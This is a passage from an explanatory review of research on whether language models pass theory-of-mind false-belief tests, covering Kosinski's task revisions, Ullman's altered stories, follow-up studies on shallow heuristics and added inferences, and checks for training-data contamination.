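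The belief prompts no longer contain "believes" or "thinks", which removes any hint those words may have given about the answer. In the popcorn story, Sam phones a friend about the bag she found, and the model completes a sentence about what the bag is full of. In the cat story, the model completes a sentence about where John will look.

Kosinski repeated his sentence-by-sentence analysis with GPT-4, but the new version is less informative in one respect. In the original analysis of the cat story, Mark first moved the cat while John was watching, and davinci-003's prediction followed the cat to the box. The revised analysis has no such move. GPT-4's probability that John will look in the basket rises to about 100% when he puts the cat there, then stays at that level. A model that always names the last place John put the cat would produce the same graph. The control in which John is present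 rules out that shortcut, so the missing move does not seriously weaken the result.

### The new scores

Davinci-003 had solved 90% of the original tasks. It solved 60% of the revised ones before Kosinski added the controls and 20% after. The newer GPT-3.5-turbo, from March 2023, also dropped from 60% to 20% when he added them. Davinci-002 had solved 70% of the original tasks and solved 5% of the final ones. Kosinski considered a score of 20% below the average for three-year-olds, whereas in February 2023 he had put davinci-003 on a level with nine-year-olds.

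GPT-4's score fell much less, from 95% on the original tasks to 75% on the final ones, though the two figures come from different versions of the model, from March and June 2023. On the final tasks, it solved 90% of the contents tasks and 60% of the transfer tasks. Kosinski puts the 75% level with six-year-olds, though this comparison still mixes two different kinds of score. He takes GPT-4's smaller fall as a sign that its answers are robust.

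Adding the controls cut davinci-003's score from 60% to 20%. A model that always assumed the character was wrong would have scored zero, and some of the fall may be arithmetic. A task has two scenarios without the controls and eight with them, and the model has to get every scenario right. If it had a 60% chance of passing any pair of scenarios, and the pairs were independent, it would pass all four pairs 13% of the time (0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6). Errors on the same story tend to go together, so the expected figure is higher than 13%. A fall of roughly this size could therefore happen even if the true-belief stories were no harder for the model than the false-belief ones.

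Davinci-003's drop from 90% to 60% came from rewording stories that still contained a false belief, before any controls were added. So the original stories and prompts had been easier than they looked, and rewording them accounted for nearly half of the model's total loss. Kosinski does not break that loss down by the kind of change, but two obvious candidates are deleting the statement that John doesn't know what happened and deleting the word "believes."

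All-or-nothing scoring also makes the gap between models look larger. Under the same crude assumption, GPT-4's score of 75% of tasks corresponds to getting about 96% of the individual scenarios right, and davinci-003's 20% corresponds to about 82%. GPT-4 was clearly better, but davinci-003 probably still answered most of the scenarios correctly.

Kosinski's margins of error are too narrow. He gives a 95% confidence interval of 66% to 84% for GPT-4's score, which is what the usual formula gives for 80 independent tasks. There were only 40, which makes the interval about 62% to 88%. His test of the difference between contents and transfer tasks also seems to count each task twice. GPT-4 solved 18 of 20 contents tasks and 12 of 20 transfer tasks, for which the same test gives a p-value of about 0.07 instead of the 0.01 he reports. The ranking of the models still clearly holds, but the evidence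 that transfer stories are harder for GPT-4 is weaker than his p-value suggests.

The timing supports Kosinski's case that the models had not memorized his test. His research assistant wrote the false-belief scenarios in August 2021, and he says the models he tested were trained on data from before September 2021. Neither his preprint nor Ullman's alterations were on the web by then. OpenAI's later rounds of training are harder to date from outside. Kosinski grants that a model could still have learned the general plot from the decades of literature on Sally and Maxi, but he argues that adapting a remembered plot to the controls and reversals would itself take something like theory of mind.

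### The transparent bag is missing

That answer depends on what the controls require, and the revised test does not include Ullman's best-known alteration, the transparent container. In the nearest equivalent, the story states outright that Sam opens the bag and looks inside. Likewise, the cousin and Mark explicitly tell the character the truth.

This leaves room for a more elaborate template. A model could answer with the label, or with the original location, unless the text states that the character looked, was present or received the news. A model using this rule would pass every scenario in the revised test but fail on the transparent bag, where the story doesn't state that Sam looked inside and the reader has to infer from the clear plastic that Sam can see the contents. A rule linking seeing and hearing to knowing is arguably already a good part of theory of mind, and psychologists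 have had the same argument about children. Including the transparent bag would still have shown whether GPT-4 applied the rule to a case that the story did not spell out, and GPT-4 did badly on it when other researchers tried it.

Mentioning a wrong label still influenced GPT-4 somewhat, even in the control where Sam opens the bag and looks at the popcorn inside. Kosinski sampled the model's completion of that story 1,000 times, and Sam told her friend about popcorn in 88.5% of the samples and about chocolate in 11.5%. Chocolate never came up in the other two popcorn controls.

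Pang, Pang and colleagues (2025) proposed the transparent container as a diagnostic in a letter to PNAS, *Do large language models have a theory of mind?* They suspected that developers had trained or engineered newer models to solve theory-of-mind tasks, because scores had jumped so suddenly. A model trained this way should attribute false beliefs to characters in any story with the familiar pattern, even when the container is transparent. The idea came from an experiment on whether chimpanzees use their own experience with goggles to infer what a competitor can see. They also asked for tasks with radically different patterns, not just new names and objects in the old one.

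Their diagnostic would detect template learning, but it cannot distinguish deliberate training from incidental exposure. A model whose training text happened to include thousands of false-belief stories would over-apply the pattern in the same way. In Ullman's test more than two years earlier, davinci-003 had behaved as they predicted.

### If a later model passes everything

Kosinski had originally argued that if language models pass the tests, then either the models have theory of mind or the tests do not measure it, in people as well as in machines. Ullman first responded that the models do not pass, so this dilemma doesn't arise. He expected that response to stop working, because later models might well pass both the classic stories and his variations, and he set out in advance what he would conclude if they did.

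Ullman argues that one can keep trusting the tests for children and still doubt a machine that passes them, because people judge minds by what kind of thing produced the behavior as well as by test scores. A child gets vastly less text than a language model, and there are reasons to think the two are built differently. As a comparison, he describes a sensor-triggered recording that wishes people a nice day. Nobody thinks ignoring the recording is rude, though ignoring a person who said the same words would be.

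The paper with Hu and Sosa makes this point with a test of self-recognition. A researcher puts a red dot on the forehead of a child or an animal and shows it a mirror. If it touches its own forehead, it has presumably recognized itself. An engineer who knows about the test could program a robot to touch its forehead whenever its sensors detect a red dot. The robot would pass, but it would be silly to conclude that it recognizes itself or that the test is worthless for children.

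The robot example is convincing because we know the robot's program. Nobody can read a language model's procedure in the same way, and whether it resembles the robot's is in dispute. So the example shows that Kosinski's dilemma has a third option, but not that language models fall under it. Showing that would require evidence about how the models reach their answers, such as failures of the kind Ullman collected or an examination of their internal workings.

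Kosinski's final paper discusses the philosopher John Searle's Chinese Room. Searle imagined an English speaker in a room who follows written instructions for responding to Chinese messages. The replies look to people outside as if a Chinese speaker wrote them, but the person inside understands none of the messages. Searle concluded that a computer following a program does not understand either. Kosinski accepts that nobody in the room understands Chinese, but he thinks the story describes a neural network poorly. In his view, it fits a single artificial neuron, which follows fixed instructions, and the neurons in a brain don't understand anything individually either.

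He then imagines building a network one neuron at a time, starting with a single neuron, reaching a few million that can produce fluent Chinese, and ending with a perfect copy of a Chinese speaker's brain. He argues that the copy should get credit for theory of mind and the single neuron should not, so theory of mind must appear somewhere in between. He leaves the reader to decide whether present models have reached that point.

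If a perfect copy of a brain has a mind, the argument shows that a system made of simple parts can have theory of mind. Ullman had already agreed with that, writing that any human mental ability can in principle be reproduced in silicon. But the argument doesn't help place GPT-4 along the line. Kosinski himself points out that a network could become able to pass false-belief tests before, after or at the same time as it gained theory of mind. Ullman and Kosinski disagree about the evidence, specifically how much a score of 75% should change the view of someone who also knows the transparent-bag story.

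### Whether Ullman's test was a replication

FORRT, an organization that promotes open and reproducible research, keeps an online atlas of replications. Its entry for Kosinski's *Evaluating Large Language Models in Theory of Mind Tasks* lists one replication, Ullman's preprint, with the outcome "failed".

In Ullman's examples, as *Understanding Large Language Models* describes them, GPT-3.5 passes the original story and fails the altered one. The original result held up but did not extend to slightly different stories, and nothing in Ullman's paper suggests that Kosinski's scores were wrong. Ullman did not replicate the test of the forty stories in the usual sense, which would have meant repeating the procedure on new data to see whether the result returned.

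Psychologists also run conceptual replications, which test the same hypothesis with different materials. Whether Ullman's paper counts as one depends on which hypothesis Kosinski was testing. The altered stories are a fair test of the broad hypothesis that theory of mind may have emerged in davinci-003, and the model failed it. They don't test the narrow hypothesis that the model completes newly written false-belief stories correctly. Kosinski made the broad claim in his preprint's title, but his scores supported the narrow one, so the atlas's label is defensible for the title's claim but misleading for the data.

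The entry is also odd because it uses the title that Kosinski adopted in February 2024, a year after Ullman posted his reply. The study published under that title includes true-belief controls, two of them close to Ullman's own, and reports that davinci-003 solved 20% of the tasks. Ullman's result for davinci-003 is roughly what a reader of the published paper would expect. If anything failed to replicate, it was the 90% reported in the preprint. Kosinski himself showed this on all forty tasks, in a retest that the atlas does not list.

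Repeating an experiment exactly is also becoming difficult because companies withdraw old models. Pi and colleagues ran their first experiments on both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, but had to leave GPT-3.5 out of the follow-up because OpenAI had deprecated the version they had used.

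## Altering the whole test set, and finding out why models failed

In May 2023 Shapira and colleagues, including Maarten Sap from the 2022 ToMi study, repeated Kosinski's original test by rerunning his code on GPT-3.5. The model got two of the twenty transfer stories clearly wrong and answered a third in a form the scoring did not expect, so it scored 85% or 90%, depending on whether that answer counts as correct. The difference from the 100% Kosinski had reported is small, and his finding more or less held up.

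The team then applied Ullman's changes to all forty stories. A year later, Pi and colleagues took one of those changes, the transparent container, and added missing reasoning steps to the story one at a time to see which ones the models needed. Both teams found nearly the same failure rates for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on that story, but their results suggest different explanations.

### 183 items from forty stories

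The altered set has 183 items, 110 for the contents task and 73 for the transfer task. Each is a short paragraph followed by three sentences for the model to complete, as in Kosinski's original test. Shapira and colleagues named the set Adv-CSFB, for adversarial commonsense with false belief, where "adversarial" means designed to expose a weakness.

Forty of the items are Kosinski's false-belief stories. For the contents task, the team also wrote true-belief versions, in which the label is correct but the story still mentions the wrong contents, for instance because the character came in looking for them. The remaining items are Ullman's alterations, up to four for each story. One author wrote each item and another checked it. All combinations would have made 220 items, so some alterations presumably did not suit some stories.

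The true-belief items can't rule out that a model is simply repeating the label, because such a model passes both them and the false-belief items. It fails only on the altered stories.

The team tested 15 models, four from OpenAI, five from AI21 and six of Google's openly available Flan models. On the whole set, davinci-003 answered 79% of the questions correctly, davinci-002 76%, GPT-4 75% and GPT-3.5-turbo 70%. AI21's models scored between 57% and 64%, and Google's between 42% and 65%. When a story counted as solved only if all three answers were right, davinci-003 solved 61% and GPT-4 57%. GPT-4 had solved more of Kosinski's original stories than any earlier model, but it lost that lead once the altered stories were included.

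### Where the errors were

Because those averages include the factual questions and the unaltered stories, the team also scored the OpenAI models on the belief questions alone, separately for each kind of story. They gave each model one worked example from ToMi to show the format, then asked it to choose from the possible answers. These are the transfer-task results.

| Kind of transfer story | davinci-002 | GPT-4 |
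|---|---|---|
| Kosinski's original false-belief story | lower than GPT-4 | 97.5% |
| Someone the character trusts reports the move | lower than GPT-4 | 83.3% |
| The question is about the person who moved the object | 93.8% | 68.8% |
| The object is "on" the containers, not "in" them | 71.4% | 0% |
| The containers are transparent | 66.7% | 0% |

Each percentage here rests on few answers. The 53 altered transfer stories are split among four alterations, so each alteration has about 13 stories, with two belief questions per story. A gap between 83% and 69% could easily be chance, but a fall from around 70% to zero on two different alterations is too large to be chance.

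GPT-4's scores look like those of a model that names the place where the character left the object, unless the text says that the character moved the object or heard about the move. That rule would score 100% on the top three rows and zero on the bottom two. A rule without exceptions would not produce GPT-4's scores. Always naming the original place, for example, would score 100% on the original stories and zero on all four alterations.

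A system that does track beliefs would do the same if it never worked out, from "transparent" or "on the box", what somebody walking in would see. For such a system, the transparent story is another false-belief story, and the original place is the right answer. Both explanations predict the zeros, so the zeros don't show which one is correct.

Davinci-002 may have outscored GPT-4 on the last three rows without reasoning better about beliefs. In all four alterations the right answer is where the object really is, and the GPT-3 models of 2022 had tended to name the real location whatever the character knew. If that tendency explains davinci-002's scores, GPT-4 did worse because its usual error was different, not because it had lost an ability that davinci-002 had.

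On the contents task, nearly all the models from davinci-002 onward did well on the true-belief items. GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 did much worse than earlier models when the character had written the label herself or could not read it. The results for illiterate characters mean little, since neither of the two answer choices is correct. The paper is inconsistent about transparent containers, listing them among both the newer models' improvements and their declines. Pi and colleagues, who reused the transparent-container items, report a score of 18.8% for both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Guessing would give 50%, so both models mostly chose the answer that matched the label.

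Shapira and colleagues generated the answers several times, got similar results, and concluded that the models were confident even when wrong. That doesn't follow, because they had set the models to give the most probable answer every time. A model that gave the wrong word only a slightly higher probability than the right one would also have repeated it.

### The comparison with Clever Hans

Clever Hans was a horse in Berlin in the early 1900s that seemed to do arithmetic, tapping out the answers with a hoof. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst found that it was responding to small involuntary movements by its questioners. When the questioner did not know the answer, the horse usually got it wrong. Shapira and colleagues put the horse in the title of their paper because they think language models pass false-belief tests similarly, by using cues that happen to go along with the right answer. They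 call such cues shallow heuristics.

Their clearest illustration is a pair of stories they gave to ChatGPT. In the false-belief story, Natalie puts a ring in box A and leaves, and Michal moves it to box B. ChatGPT correctly said that Natalie will look in box A. In the other story, Natalie never leaves, but ChatGPT still chose box A, explaining that Natalie "did not witness Michal moving the ring". Nothing in the story implies this, and the two women are in the same room. ChatGPT seems to have assumed that Natalie left because a character usually does in this kind of story. This is one example, but the error is hard to attribute to a gap in knowledge about glass or plastic.

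Not all the errors go that way. On a sample of 400 ToMi questions, GPT-3.5 answered only 46% of the false-belief questions correctly, often naming the object's real location instead of the one the character believed. A model that had learned "the character is always wrong" would not make that mistake. If GPT-3.5 had such a template, something about the wording or format of ToMi's computer-generated stories kept GPT-3.5 from applying it.

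The team offers two other reasons why models might prefer the wrong answer. First, people seldom write down the obvious, so written text overrepresents surprises. In most altered stories the character turns out to be right, which makes a dull story, and a model trained on text may favor a more surprising ending. Second, developers train chat models to follow instructions and be helpful, so these models may assume that every detail in a prompt matters, including a label that the story has made irrelevant.

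Shapira and colleagues concluded that models have some theory-of-mind ability, but not a robust one. They added that a model that fails even one theory-of-mind task does not have theory of mind in general, and that passing one task doesn't prove that it does. This rule is stricter than Ullman's position, and too strict. People also do worse on altered stories, and nobody takes their errors to mean that they can't attribute beliefs.

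The comparison with the horse is also less exact than it looks. Pfungst could remove the cue without changing the arithmetic, so the horse's failure when the questioner did not know the answer showed that it could not do sums. Ullman's alterations remove the cue but also change the problem. When the bag becomes transparent, the model has to draw a conclusion that the original story did not require, so a model that fails may be unable to track beliefs, or it may only have failed to draw that extra conclusion.

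### Adding one inference at a time

Pi and colleagues set out to find the extra step. Two of the four researchers, Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, had worked on the 2022 study with balanced passages. Their method is called SCALPEL, for Selective Comparison of Adversarial Linguistic Prompts to Explain Lacunae. It borrows from research on how people read, in which psychologists compare sentences that differ in only one respect. A researcher takes a story that a model fails, lists the inferences a reader has to make, and writes them into the story one by one. If the model improves when the story states an inference, it was probably not making that inference itself.

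They applied it to the transparent version of the contents task. In one story, a transparent container in a freezer holds ice cream but is labeled "jam". Anna finds it, reads the label and is delighted, and the model has to choose whether she loves eating ice cream or jam. To answer "ice cream", a reader has to understand that people can see into a transparent container, that someone reading its label is also looking at the container, and that someone who looks at ice cream recognizes it.

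The team collected 20 answers to each of 14 such stories from versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 released in 2023. They kept the normal randomness in the models' choice of words, so the percentages show how often each model would answer correctly. This fixes the problem with the earlier repetitions.

| Wording of the story | Inference it spells out | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "transparent container" (the altered story as it stood) | none | 22% | 20% |
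| "see-through container" | what "transparent" means | 19% | 20% |
| a transparent container "that anyone can see inside of" | people can see the contents | 19% | 20% |
| She reads the label, then looks at the container | a reader of the label also looks at the container | 37% | 40% |
| She looks carefully at the container, then reads the label | the same, in reverse order | 33% | 36% |
| She reads, looks "and recognizes what is inside" | seeing the contents means recognizing them | 54% | 90% |
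| She reads, looks "and recognizes what it says" (control) | none | not tested | 27% |
| She reads, looks "and visualizes what is inside" (control) | none | not tested | 56% |

Explaining transparency did not help either model. Telling them that Anna looks at the container raised both scores significantly, but they stayed below the 50% expected from guessing. Telling them that she recognizes what is inside raised GPT-4's score to 90%, with an improvement in 13 of the 14 stories, but raised GPT-3.5's only to about the level of guessing.

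The look-then-read version tests a simpler explanation for the gain. When Anna reads the label before looking at the container, the story mentions the container last, and a model might favor whatever came up most recently. Reversing the order lowered each model's score by about four percentage points, so the order explains little of the gain.

The two control sentences test whether the big jump came from something other than the inference. "Recognizes what it says" is the same length but is about the label. GPT-4 scored 27% with it, so a longer story is not enough. "Visualizes what is inside" mentions Anna's mind without stating that she knows what she is looking at. GPT-4 scored 56% with it, so mentioning a mental state helps a good deal but does not raise the score to 90%.

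Both controls are imperfect. The team also wanted to know whether a longer story helps by putting more distance between the label and the question, but "what it says" refers to the label again just before the question. That may be why this version did worse than the one in which Anna only looks. "Visualizes" is ambiguous because someone who has read "jam" could visualize jam. The team devised both controls after seeing the main results, so they were not preregistered, and it could run them only on GPT-4.

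### How much the 90% shows

Pi and colleagues think their results make it unlikely that the models pass false-belief tests by superficial matching alone. Their stories with added inferences are no closer to Kosinski's originals than the altered stories are, so resemblance to familiar text should not have raised the scores. But Pi and colleagues conclude that the models fall short of human theory of mind, because a person would not need to be told that someone who looks at ice cream recognizes it.

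The sentence that worked nearly gives the answer away. If Anna recognizes what is inside the container, she knows it is ice cream, so the model no longer has to work out her belief from what she can see. It only has to connect what she knows with what she loves eating, and ignore the label. The 90% result is good evidence that GPT-4 does not automatically answer with the label, but weak evidence that it can attribute beliefs, since the hint mostly stated the belief.

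Shapira and colleagues warned about this kind of help when they discussed the limitations of their paper. They had deliberately left prompts that ask a model to reason step by step out of their tests of the altered stories. They accepted that such prompts might well raise GPT-4's scores where it did badly, but worried that too much guidance would reveal the structure of the task, as the horse's questioners had revealed the answer. That worry applies more directly to a sentence that states what Anna recognizes than to a request to think carefully.

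The evidence is also narrow, covering one of Ullman's eight alterations and two models from 2023. Each percentage is based on 280 answers, 20 for each of 14 stories, and repeated answers to the same story are weak evidence of how the model would handle a new one. The very large test statistics in the paper, up to a z-value of 30, mostly reflect this repetition. It is more useful to know that GPT-4 improved on 13 of the 14 stories. Scores also varied widely between stories, and the study does not explain why.

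### Side demand or part of the ability

Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, explain in general terms why failing a task need not mean lacking the ability it tests. They define a task demand as a feature of a test that makes it harder in a way unrelated to that ability. In their example, using bigger numbers in a sum adds no task demand, because the extra difficulty is still arithmetic. Turning the sum into a word problem does add one, because a child might fail by misreading the problem.

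They tested whether such demands hurt weaker models more by giving 13 openly available models, with between 1 and 70 billion parameters, the same problems in two formats. For number puzzles, a model either had to write out the answer or only had to give the right answer a higher probability than the wrong ones. For grammar, the researchers either asked the model which of two sentences was grammatical or checked which one it gave a higher probability.

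The more demanding format usually produced lower scores, and the gap shrank as models got bigger. The effect of size was statistically significant in three of the four areas tested. In one model tracked through training, abilities also appeared earlier with the easier format.

None of the problems involved beliefs, so the study bears on false-belief stories only by analogy. It applies directly to how the tests were given. Kosinski and Ullman had the models complete a sentence and looked at the probabilities, while Shapira and colleagues had them choose from a list in writing. Shapira and colleagues report that chat models sometimes replied "none of the above" or "both", so some of the models' errors may come from the format. The format can't explain many of them, because Pi and colleagues used much the same one and got GPT-4 to 90% with one extra sentence.

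Knowing that people can see through transparent plastic is surely a task demand rather than part of theory of mind, and Shapira and colleagues remark that a blind baby would not know it either. But explaining it helped neither model. The gains came from adding sentences about Anna, first that she looks and then that she recognizes what she sees. Pi and colleagues accept that those inferences are arguably part of theory of mind, so if GPT-4 was missing them, that does little to excuse its failure.

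In *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models*, Hu, Sosa and Ullman sort misleading results into models that are right for the wrong reasons and models that are wrong for the wrong reasons. A model could be right for the wrong reason even if the story follows no template. If a fork moves from the kitchen to the bedroom, a model might say that its owner will look in the kitchen because forks are usually in kitchens. Kosinski's reversed stories guard against this, since the fork would start in the bedroom and "kitchen" would be the wrong answer.

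A single word can make a model fail an altered item. In one, a hard drive contains audio files but is "confusingly" labeled "video files". A new engineer finds it, and her boss tells her to ignore the label. Hu, Sosa and Ullman argue that "confusingly" leads a reader to expect someone to get confused, which favors the wrong answer. The same word appears in the unaltered story, where it favors the right answer. It may therefore have made the original item easier and the altered one harder, for reasons unrelated to beliefs.

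The same paper also points out that a child watching the Sally-Anne puppet show decides for herself what to attend to, whereas a reader assumes that the writer mentioned each thing for a reason. A story that reports the label on a transparent bag therefore seems to imply that the label matters. People can override that assumption when they suspect a trick question, but a chat model trained to be cooperative may be worse at doing so.

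How strict a test should be depends on its purpose, according to Hu, Sosa and Ullman. A company that wants to use a model where it could hurt people by misreading them should test it on the hardest stories it can find, and the reason for a failure hardly matters. A scientist who wants to know whether a model attributes beliefs needs stories that test little else. But as models improve, the stories they still fail become longer and more complicated, so a failure reveals less about whether they attribute beliefs.

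### Evidence that would separate the two readings

A strong tendency to answer with the label or the original place fits GPT-3.5's existing results better than a missing side inference does. Spelling out every inference, including that Anna recognizes the contents, only brought its score to 54%, so a missing side inference cannot explain most of its failures. Kosinski's true-belief controls also state what the character saw or heard, and the same version of GPT-3.5 solved 20% of his final tasks.

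Shapira and colleagues also argue against the side-inference reading by pointing out that the models failed simple stories with no transparent containers. They rewrote 30 ToMi stories as sentence completions to match Kosinski's format. GPT-3.5 followed the events but still got many of the beliefs wrong. It correctly answered all the questions about where the object really was and 90% of those about where it had been, but 73% of those about where a character would look and 40% of those about where one character thought another would look.

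GPT-4's results are harder to interpret. The version that went from 20% to 90% with the right hint also solved 75% of Kosinski's final tasks. This suggests that it could use information about what a character knows when the story included it, but often failed to infer that information when the story did not. This could be described as a template with exceptions or as belief tracking with a gap, and both descriptions predict the same answers to every story it was given in these studies.

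Pi and colleagues wrote the inferences into the story but did not ask GPT-4 to make them. Asking GPT-4 separately, after the unmodified story, whether Anna can tell what is in the container would show whether it fails to make the inference or makes it but still answers according to the label.

Another approach is to keep the inference and remove everything that resembles the classic test. For example, a model could be told that a freezer holds two unlabeled tubs of ice cream, one clear and one opaque, and asked which tub Anna will pick up first if she wants ice cream. The model still has to work out what Anna can see through the clear plastic and what she therefore believes, but nobody has been misled and nothing has moved. If a model gets this right but fails the labeled version, it can make the inference, but something it learned about labeled containers in stories interferes. A model that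 fails both can't make the inference.

On the transparent transfer stories, scores fell from 67% for davinci-002 to zero for GPT-4. This counts against the idea that the altered stories are hard mainly because of extra demands, since Hu and Frank's findings suggest that more capable models should cope with those demands better. But the fall does not rule out that both models lack one particular inference. If they do, the model that is better at tracking beliefs will be wrong more consistently, because it always applies the belief it has worked out, while the weaker model's answers are closer to guesses.

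These experiments need people as well as models. Neither study gave its stories to human readers, so we don't know how far GPT-4's 20% is below human performance on the same 14 stories. Pi and colleagues suggest testing people with their added sentences to see which steps they find difficult. If readers also did better when told that Anna recognizes the ice cream, the original story would be partly responsible for the models' errors.

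## Checking whether the tests were in the training data

Most of the evidence for contamination so far comes from models that wrongly give the usual answer to an altered story, from which researchers infer that the models learned the usual story. Researchers can check more directly by examining the training data, or by testing whether a model's score drops on items it can't have trained on.

In *Task Contamination*, Li and Flanigan (2024) distinguish two kinds of exposure. A model may have trained on a test's items and answers, which it could then recall, or on other examples of the same kind of task, from which it could learn a template.

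Li and Flanigan gave 12 models, five of them from OpenAI's GPT-3 series, 16 tests that involved sorting text into categories. The models were much more likely to beat a program that always gives the most common answer if the test had come out before the developer collected the training data. Newer tests don't seem to be harder, since models trained specifically for each test scored about the same on old and new ones. None of the tests involved theory of mind, but the results show that exposure to a test during training can raise scores considerably.

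Li and Flanigan also explain why contamination is hard to establish. If a search of the training text finds the test, or the model reproduces its exact wording, the model almost certainly saw it in training. If neither happens, the model may still have seen it, because the training text may contain the same item in a different format. Comparing scores on older and newer tests catches more cases, but those scores can differ for other reasons.

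### Reciting the Sally-Anne test

Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *ToMBench*, wrote a new set of theory-of-mind questions because they suspected that models had trained on the published ones. To support this, they asked the June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 for an example of the Sally-Anne test and its answer. Both models told the story with the marble, the basket and the box and gave the right answer, and GPT-4 also mentioned that Sally goes for a walk.

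These are close paraphrases of the published test, not word-for-word copies. But a model could hardly have guessed Sally, Anne, a marble, a basket and a box, so the training data of both models must have included the test or descriptions of it.

The result doesn't show how much the exposure helps. People who have taken a course in developmental psychology can also recite the Sally-Anne test, and that is no reason to doubt their theory of mind. The prompt also named the test, so it didn't check whether the models recognize the story without the name. Better evidence of recognition would be a model naming the test unprompted while working through a story, and researchers can look for this in reasoning models, which write out their steps.

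Li and Flanigan ran a stronger version of this check on Spider, a test in which models translate sentences into a formal language. They counted how many of Spider's examples each model reproduced exactly, and found a correlation of 0.88 between these counts and the models' scores. This doesn't prove that memorizing caused the scores, because better models may both memorize more and score higher. Researchers could do the same with false-belief stories by checking whether the models that recite the most published stories also do best on new ones.

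GPT-4 trailed a group of graduate students by about ten percentage points across the eight tasks in *ToMBench*, but its November 2023 version beat them on the newly written false-belief questions, where the students scored 86.8%. Chen and colleagues thought that exposure also explained this result, because published false-belief stories are plentiful and follow a strict template that a model can carry over to new stories.

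They did not test this, and there is at least one other explanation. *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans* suggests that people find false-belief stories hard because they have to set aside what they know, whereas a model with no point of view may have nothing to set aside. GPT-3 tends to name the object's real location, which counts somewhat against this explanation.

### What the dates rule out

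Kosinski dated his stories to August 2021 and the models' training data to before September 2021. Taken literally, these dates overlap by a few weeks. The main protection against recall is that the stories were unpublished at the time.

According to the OpenAI dates that Li and Flanigan list for the GPT-3 series, the training data ran to October 2019 for davinci-001, June 2021 for davinci-002 and davinci-003, and September 2021 for GPT-3.5-turbo. Their list doesn't include GPT-4.

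A cutoff date covers the text a company collected, but not necessarily what users typed into its models later. Li and Flanigan give the example of FOMC, a test that came out after the cutoff for the GPT-3 series. Later GPT-3 models still did notably well on it. Its creators had tried it on GPT-3 beforehand, and Li and Flanigan suspect that OpenAI used those inputs to update its models.

Something similar could have happened to Kosinski's stories. He ran them through OpenAI's models in January 2023, and the GPT-4 version in his final test dates from June. Even if OpenAI trained on his inputs, they did not include the answers. Li and Flanigan point out that seeing a question helps a model only if the right answer comes with it, so someone at OpenAI would have had to add the answers.

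The dates are most convincing for Kosinski's last revisions to the tasks, which he made in November 2023. The June 2023 version of GPT-4 can't have been trained on them unless OpenAI changed the model without changing its label.

None of this rules out template learning. The plot has been public since 1983, so every model in these studies could have learned it, and there is no unexposed model to compare them with.

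The dates show that exposure alone did not enable models to pass. The classic stories had been in the literature for more than thirty years when davinci-001's training data ended in October 2019, yet the model solved fewer than half of Kosinski's original tasks. Davinci-003 beat davinci-002 even though they have the same cutoff, so newer web text can't explain the difference. Davinci-003's extra training on human feedback might explain it, either because it included similar stories or because it made the model better at following any story.

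Li and Flanigan found that between davinci-001 and davinci-002, scores rose on tests published before 2021 and fell on tests published later. They concluded that OpenAI's instruction training had favored certain older tests. If it had also favored the published theory-of-mind tests, models should do worse on new items written to match them.

### Published items against new ones

James Strachan and eleven colleagues made this comparison in 2023 and published it in 2024 as *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans*. They tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and LLaMA2-70B, an open-weight model whose parameters anyone can download. Each model took each of five tests 15 times, in separate chats. The team also recruited 250 people online, about 50 for each test. They excluded 13 people in total who appeared to have used a language model to write their answers or who had not answered the questions.

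The team wrote new items for the four publicly available tests, keeping the logic of the old items and changing the people, places and objects.

| Test | What the test-taker has to work out | Published items | New items | Scores on new items compared with published ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False belief | where a character will look for an object | 4 | 3 | near perfect on both, for people and models |
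| Faux pas | whether a speaker knew that a remark would hurt | 10 | 5 | higher for people, lower for GPT-3.5, no clear difference for GPT-4 and LLaMA2-70B |
| Hinting | what a speaker is indirectly asking for | 10 | 6 | higher for people and LLaMA2-70B, no clear difference for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 |
| Strange stories | why a character says or does something that isn't literally true | 8 | 4 | no clear difference for people or models |

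The fifth test, on irony, used 12 items that were not publicly available, so the team wrote no new ones.

Strachan and colleagues planned to treat a clearly lower score on the new items as a strong sign that a model had trained on the published ones. Only GPT-3.5 scored clearly lower, and only on faux pas. They doubted that training on the published items explained the drop, because GPT-3.5 had failed nearly all of those faux pas items too. When LLaMA2-70B did better on the new hinting items, they concluded that those items were easier, as they were for people.

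This is good evidence that the models did not depend on remembering particular items. The review chapter *Understanding Large Language Models* repeats the criticism that GPT-4 may have memorized the wording of the tests in this study, but doesn't mention the new items the team wrote to address that criticism.

The evidence is weaker for small effects. With only 15 sessions per model, the team also calculated Bayes factors, which compare how well the data fit a difference between old and new items with how well they fit no difference. A value of 1 favors neither. The reported values for the models range from 0.43 to 1.46, so a modest benefit from exposure remains possible. People found the new faux pas and hinting items easier than the old ones, so a model that scored equally on both may still have had some help with the old ones. The team tested people and models separately and did not test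 whether the gap between old and new items differed between people and models.

The new items also always came last in a chat, after the model had practiced on the published ones. This order probably mattered little for GPT-4 and LLaMA2-70B, whose scores on the published items did not change with the items' position in the chat.

### Why new stories can't catch a template

The near-perfect false-belief scores rule out less than they seem to. Strachan and colleagues acknowledge that their new items are a control "of limited strength" for false belief and faux pas, because those tests have a regular structure that a model can exploit without remembering any particular item.

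Their true-belief stories don't solve this. In those stories, the second character moves a different object and leaves the first character's object where it was, so the first character will look in the original place, as in the false-belief stories. A model that always names the place where the first character left the object passes both kinds of story, but could not do so in Kosinski's revised test.

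In Nature Human Behaviour's *Peer Review Information*, one referee objected on similar grounds that the new stories all still follow the same plot, in which one character puts something away and leaves, and another character moves it. As an example, the referee gave GPT-4 a story about two friends going to a concert. Anna puts the tickets in the side pocket of her purse and leaves the purse with Beth. While Anna is away, Beth only thinks about taking the tickets out. She moves them to the front pocket after Anna has come back. GPT-4 answered that Anna would look in the side pocket. That answer is not absurd, because the story doesn't say that Anna watched Beth move the tickets, and the referee guessed that psychologists skimming the text might make the same mistake.

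After the referee's report, Strachan and colleagues adapted four of Ullman's changes to each of three false-belief stories and tested the altered stories on people as well as models. A fresh group of 757 people read one story each, about 50 per story, and each model answered every story 15 times. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 failed when the containers were transparent, when the object was "on" the containers, and when the person moving the object told the other character about it. People also failed the transparent and "on" versions, tending to say that the character would look where she had left the object.

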